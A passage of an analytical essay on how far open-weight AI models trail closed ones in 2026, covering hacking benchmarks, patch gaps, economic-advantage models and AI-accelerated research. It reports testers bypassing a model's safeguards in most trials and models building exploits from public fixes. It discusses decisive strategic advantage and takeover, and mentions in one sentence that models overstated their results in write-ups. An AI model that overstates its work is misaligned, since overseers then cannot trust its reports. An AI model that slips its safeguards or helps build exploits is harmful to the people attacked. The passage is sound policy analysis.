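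The best closed models have improved since April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score GLM-5.3 at 160 on the cybersecurity index, against 171 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking task a leading model can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At a lag of 5.7 months, the best closed models can handle tasks about twice as long as the best open ones can.

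Open models seem to be further behind at hacking (six to seven months) than in general (93 days, according to Raschka). But the 93-day figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out after Lee and Barry's analysis. Moonshot's own tests suggest that this model may be better at hacking than GLM-5.3, so the hacking estimate could already be out of date.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. If K3's true success rate were above about 7%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all 41 tasks.

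With credit for partial progress, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The best closed models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that K3 may have learned from Claude's outputs on coding but not on hacking, because Anthropic blocks advanced attacks.

K3 did better on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models.

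K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with seven for the best model. That gap matters much more to a spy who wants to get into one particular network, especially if a failed attempt alerts the defenders, than to a criminal who would accept any victim. The criminal could try 1,000 equally weak networks and still break into about 100 at K3's success rate, compared with about 700 at the best model's.

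The test can't show what would happen on a real network. The simulation had no active defenders or defensive software, and it didn't penalize the models for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers had also built in a path to the goal. They concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in.

The test may also exaggerate how much a criminal loses by using K3 instead of a closed model. The institutes turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions have safeguards on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

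K3's zero on the most serious attacks was soon a poor guide to what other open models could do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that, among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GLM-5.3. In later tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

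### How long did the defenders' head start last?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but didn't offer it to the public. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software could use the model to find flaws in their own code. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries. Many of the new organisations provided power, water or health care, sectors the first group hardly covered.

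In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models had arrived. The first one Anthropic recognised as similar, GLM-5.3, came out in August, sooner than expected, so the first partners had a head start of four to five months and the June group had two to three.

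Mythos Preview scores 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, five points above GLM-5.3, so the head start may have lasted longer for the hardest attacks. But GLM-5.3 is easier to misuse. Fasano and colleagues got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and the same methods failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent testers should check this comparison.

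### What did the defenders repair?

Companies that controlled their own code used the time to find and fix many flaws. In the first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October.

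Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, the projects' maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Checking the model's findings also took a long time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months but could check only about 6,000 by hand. At that pace, checking the other 23,000 would take almost two more years, several times as long as the head start.

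*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, used Anthropic's public list to argue that Glasswing had achieved little. It counted 37,966 findings in November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. These figures make the project look worse than it was, because nobody had checked most of the findings yet. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, the list also covers only open-source software, so it leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products.

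VulnCheck's stronger evidence is that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the list since September but only 15 fixes. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so the true number of fixes is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher to keep up with the findings.

### Attacks made from published fixes

A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who update slowly. But Firefox is open source, so anyone can see the repaired code before most users receive it. Security researchers call the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it the patch gap.

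*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information public at the time. Each attack let a website read files on a visitor's computer without any further action by the visitor. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12 hours. The computing cost about $1,000 per version.

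That price excludes preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, or at least $16,000 per version, though an attacker who kept the same set-up would pay much less for later versions. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate flaw that Mozilla fixed on 27 October, so new attacks should be harder. The researchers spent about as much on Chrome without success.

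Once an open model can use a public fix to build an attack, its lag behind the frontier matters much less than how quickly users receive the fix. If a user receives the fix G days after it becomes public, and the attack takes E days to build, the user is exposed for G − E days.

| Time until the user has the fix | Exposed if the attack takes 48 hours | Exposed if it takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
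| 3 days | 1 day | 2.5 days |
| 7 days | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 30 days | 28 days | 29.5 days |
| 90 days | 88 days | 89.5 days |

Suppose the newest closed model can build an attack in 12 hours and an older open model needs 48. An attacker with the newer model gains a day and a half. If the victim takes 30 days to update instead of 7, the attacker gains 23 days.

Firefox and Chrome now update every week. Ament and colleagues think that may still be too slow and recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

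This also limits what restricted release can achieve. A flaw that only Mythos Preview could find might have stayed secret for months. When a partner publishes the repair, people who update quickly are safer, but those who don't may be in more danger than before.

### Who bears the cost?

Attackers with older models probably lose little, at least against weak targets. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reported in September that opportunistic attackers still succeed by exploiting years-old flaws, and that there was no sign yet of an increase in attacks using previously unknown ones. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities whose discovery is credited to Anthropic. The newest model should matter more to an attacker whose target has already fixed the old flaws.

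Defenders without access to the newest models lose more. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that advanced defensive tools should also be available to open-source developers and small security teams. The argument has some merit. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI models tried to break into its systems in July. But a better model mainly helps people find flaws, and many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

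It is too early to say how much damage open models will do. In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been an open model in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. A wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, called "Black October", then strained the teams who respond to attacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. Much of the wave consisted of newly disclosed flaws, which create a lot of repair work but don't all lead to attacks.

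Organisations that can't keep up with patches are in the worst position. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open release who says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. If a hospital takes 60 days to install a patch and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, the attacker has 58 days to use it. An extra month of lag would delay this danger once, by 30 days, whereas installing patches 30 days sooner would cut the hospital's exposure to every flaw by 30 days.

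## When would a lead of a few months become decisive?

A lead of a few months would become decisive if it let the leader improve faster than followers could copy. AI already seems to speed up research at Anthropic, perhaps twofold. But followers have probably sped up too, and there is no clear evidence yet that their lag in months is growing.

### The same delay under three kinds of growth

The effect of a constant delay of L months depends on how the leader's level of capability, F, changes with time.

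With linear progress, F(t) = a + bt, and the follower always trails by the same amount, bL. With exponential progress, F(t) = a·e^(gt), and the leader is always e^(gL) times as capable. Progress speeds itself up when the growth rate rises with the level already reached. The simplest example is dF/dt = F²/K, which gives F(t) = K / (T − t). The leader is then

1 + L / (T − t)

times as capable as the follower, and this ratio grows as month T approaches.

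The table compares the three for a three-month delay. In each case, the leader starts at 100 and initially gains 10 points a month (b = 10, g = 0.1, K = 1,000, T = 10).

| Month | Linear: leader, follower (ratio) | Exponential | Self-accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 70 (1.4) | 100, 74 (1.35) | 100, 77 (1.3) |
| 6 | 160, 130 (1.2) | 182, 135 (1.35) | 250, 143 (1.75) |
| 9 | 190, 160 (1.2) | 246, 182 (1.35) | 1,000, 250 (4) |

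The three columns look much the same at month 0, so a single measurement of the gap can't show which kind of growth is under way. The self-accelerating formula reaches infinity in month 10, but compute or something else would run out first, so the formula can only describe one phase of growth.

Even in the self-accelerating case, the follower reaches 1,000 in month 12, so the leader has only three months to use its fourfold advantage to gain something lasting, such as a larger share of the world's chips.

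### Sytsma's model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models how a temporary lead could become lasting. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that widens through economic feedback until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The model follows three gaps between a leading and a following economy. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how good their technology is. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how widely they use AI, and the hardware gap, h, is the difference in their capacity to run it. All are logarithms, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. They change as follows:

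dx/dt = φ + λ_x·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + λ_z·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + λ_h·h + μ·y

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which fades after some months. Each λ describes what a gap does by itself. It is negative if imitation closes the gap and positive if the gap feeds its own growth. The other terms link the gaps:

- β is how much an economy's AI improves through use.
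- ρ is how much better AI increases use.
- μ is how much a lead in income, y, adds to hardware.
- τ holds back deployment when hardware is short.

The simplest case has plenty of hardware and investment that responds at once, so that y = x + z. Once the head start is over, and with a and b as the rates at which imitation closes the two gaps, the equations reduce to

dx/dt = −a·x + β·z

dz/dt = −b·z + ρ·x

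The deployment gap stops changing when z = ρx/b. Substituting this into the first equation gives dx/dt = (βρ/b − a)·x, so the technology gap shrinks only if

a·b > β·ρ

This shortcut gives the same condition as the full solution. The gaps close if the product of the two damping rates exceeds the product of the two feedback rates.

Suppose both damping rates are 0.3 a year, so their product is 0.09. If both feedback rates are 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is below 0.09, and the gaps close. If both are 0.4, their product is 0.16, which is above 0.09, and the gaps widen. A leader with initial gaps of 0.1 in both technology and deployment starts with 22% more income than the follower. After 20 years, that advantage has fallen below 3% in the first case, but in the second the leader has 4.4 times the follower's income.

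The size of the initial lead doesn't affect which of these happens. In the second case, halving the lead means the gap reaches any given size about seven years later, but it still keeps widening. If λ_x is positive, so that better AI directly speeds up AI research by more than imitation offsets, the technology gap widens even if deployment adds nothing.

Scarce hardware can also preserve a lead. If imitation closes the hardware gap at rate c, a hardware-limited economy diverges when β·μ > a·(c − μ). With a and c at 0.2 and a strong learning effect (β = 0.9), μ must exceed about 0.036, which on Sytsma's scale means investing an extra 3.6% of GDP a year in AI infrastructure. By comparison, world spending on cloud infrastructure was about 0.4% of GDP in late 2025.

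### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true rates, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Sytsma counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for the full 20 years.

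| Head start | Gaps close (fast investment) | Hundredfold gap (fast) | Gaps close (slow investment) | Hundredfold gap (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed. In the remaining runs, about 28% of the total, the gaps were widening but still modest, and after 20 years the leader had about 1.3 times the follower's income on average.

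These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew λ_x evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so a technology lead feeds itself in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) were among these. Another 80 got there by reinvesting income in hardware, and two through learning from deployment alone. About 78% of the runs with a self-feeding technology lead reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others.

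The result therefore depends mostly on λ_x, whose upper limit of 0.5 is partly a guess. Sytsma assumed that automated research makes software progress four times as fast and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra progress after imitation. If the leader kept only a twentieth, the limit would be about 0.1. At the lower limit, where imitation is fastest, a technology gap still takes 2.3 years to halve, though open-weight models have usually matched closed ones within a year. Sytsma's technology gap covers more than AI models, but the range still seems to overstate the leader's advantage.

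Even the extreme outcomes took years. In Sytsma's shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years when the technology lead was self-reinforcing, though some of those runs took only three. The median was about 14.5 years when the lead wasn't self-reinforcing.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do after the leader's income reached five times its own. The more effective package slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware.

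| Strength of the package | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-feeding technology lead | Hundredfold gap avoided, other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Strong | 12% | 93% |

A package that mainly limited the leader's markets abroad worked less well, preventing at most 1% of hundredfold gaps where the lead was self-feeding and 19% where it was not.

Acting earlier helped most against a self-reinforcing lead, where the strong package could prevent about a quarter of the extreme outcomes. The results only partly support Sytsma's conclusion that timing matters more than strength. When the lead wasn't self-reinforcing, strength made a large difference, and the strong package worked about equally well over a range of early starting points.

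### The assumption that AI replaces all human labour

The model assumes that AI can do any work a person can do, so an economy's labour is its people plus its AI workers, and the last AI worker adds as much as the first. Today's AI is far from able to do all of that work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

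An appendix to the RAND report relaxes the assumption. While people still do much of the work, extra AI adds less to output, which weakens every feedback that runs through deployment. In the earlier example, halving the product of the feedback rates from 0.16 to 0.08 would put it below the damping product of 0.09, and the gaps would close. Sytsma says weaker substitution doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive advantage but would probably change the timing.

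The assumption also largely excludes Narayanan and Kapoor's case, in which people and organisations limit how fast an economy can use AI. The model does not explicitly include trade or alliances, and it assumes the leader never loses control of its AI.

### Can gradual progress produce a decisive lead?

A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world. Many people thought this would require a sudden jump by a single project, which they considered unlikely. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) replied that gradual progress could be enough.

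If AI brought a change like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would contain as much progress as 30 ordinary years. Kokotajlo argued that a 30-year lead has historically been enough for a nation to gain a decisive advantage. A project could keep its lead partly by hoarding its discoveries while still using everyone else's.

Today's lag is much too short to contain 30 years of ordinary progress without an enormous acceleration. For a three-month lead, progress would have to be 120 times as fast as normal. At twice the normal speed, a three-month lead is worth six ordinary months.

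The main reply is that imitation may speed up as well. If progress becomes k times as fast and leaks become m times as fast, a lead of L months shrinks to L/m months, which contain

L × k / m

months of ordinary progress. If k and m are both 10, today's three-month lead is still worth only three ordinary months. Kokotajlo accepted that the argument would fail if leaks became ten or more times as fast. In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo called one of the key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version.

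Keeping its best model to itself also costs a company the revenue that pays for its next one, although selling the model gives rivals outputs to copy. But a government could fund a secret project, and a company might accept the lost revenue if using the model for its own AI research were worth more than selling it.

Imitation might not keep up with research either. A follower can use AI to analyse the leader's model and write the code for its own, but it must still wait for a large training run to finish. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest if the leader can make most of its gains without a new large run, because the follower's catch-up time would then stop shrinking while the leader kept improving.

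### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from the evaluation group METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

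The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Nobody outside can check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other AI developers.

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI helps individual researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who is at METR but didn't work on the assessment, explains why:

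1. Capability depends on training compute as well as better methods. If compute doesn't grow any faster, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments too. If labour and experiments matter equally, improving methods m times as fast with the same compute takes m² times the labour, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

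Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. But if people still had to do a tenth of the old work at the old speed, AI could make them at most ten times as productive. A tenfold gain would require AI to make almost all the other work nearly instant, which is hard to reconcile with how models perform when they work alone.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, which the models had never seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after using thousands of dollars of computing time on experiments. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models overstated their results in their write-ups.

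Yet Fable 5 was very useful to people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about four months before Fable 5, so being four months behind made this task take about 80% longer. In Merali's experiments with chatbots, the same delay added less than 3% to task time. METR's pilot used only one task, with an easily measured goal, and newer models may speed up other research much less. But the pilot suggests that a lag in models slows an AI laboratory far more than an ordinary office.

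The results are compatible if AI now does much of the engineering while people still choose what to try. A feedback loop can begin before AI can work alone, as long as AI makes human researchers faster. Owen and Bye's test suggests that the loop still depends heavily on people, who could become the bottleneck. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

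### The forecasts for 2027

METR's assessment changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, but in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely moved. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029.

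By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected such AI in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

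Several methods gave similar dates. Simple extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Many of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.3 times, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would account for an acceleration of only about 1.24 times.

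The evidence indicates that AI research is accelerating, but it isn't enough to predict with confidence when that research will be fully automated. Even if the forecasts are right, the first developer to automate its research might not keep the advantage. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

### What would a growing delay look like?

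Suppose a follower was three months behind in October 2025, and the leader then became p times as fast while the follower continued at its old pace. After t months, the backward-looking lag would be

t − (t − 3) / p

For p = 2, this is (t + 3) / 2. The table compares the prediction with lags that analysts have measured for open-weight models.

| Date | Predicted lag if only the leader doubled its pace | Measured lag |
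|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2026 | 4 months | 4 months (average for January to May, ECI) |
| Mid-July 2026 | 6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months (Kimi K3, estimated ECI) |
| Early November 2026 | 8 months | 2 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index) |

The spring figure is weak evidence that the lag was growing, and the November figure doesn't fit that pattern. Even if the leader were only 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's estimate when it includes all developers' models, the lag should have been almost six months by November. The most likely explanation is that followers sped up too. But the November figure comes from a different index, and K3.1 Pro may have been closer to the frontier on that index's tests than on others. An ECI score for K3.1 Pro would make the comparison much fairer.

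Several other measurements would help to tell a constant delay from a growing one:

- **The lag on private tests.** WeirdML's developers put it at eight to ten months. If it rose over several generations of models, the delay would probably be growing. One late release would show very little.
- **How much each model speeds up research.** METR could repeat its pilot with the best open-weight model. If the leader's model saved more and more time compared with an open one a constant three months older, the capability gap would be widening even though the delay wasn't.
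- **Invention without people.** A model that matched the human method in a test like Owen and Bye's would remove one of the best reasons to think that people still limit the pace.
- **Shares of computing power.** In Sytsma's hardware loop, the leader spends its extra income on chips faster than followers can. Its share of the world's AI compute would keep rising, and AI revenue rather than outside investors would pay for the increase.
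- **Learning from customers.** If developers with more users improved faster than others with similar compute, deployment would be feeding back into technology.
- **Secret models.** If leaders used their best models internally for longer before releasing them, the public lag could stay at three months while the true one grew.

Some of this will be difficult to track. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

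The recent restrictions on distillation and chips could also lengthen the lag in early 2027, and they are the more likely cause if the lag grows while the frontier advances at its usual pace. Self-reinforcing research becomes the better explanation if the frontier speeds up and even followers with plenty of chips fall further behind.
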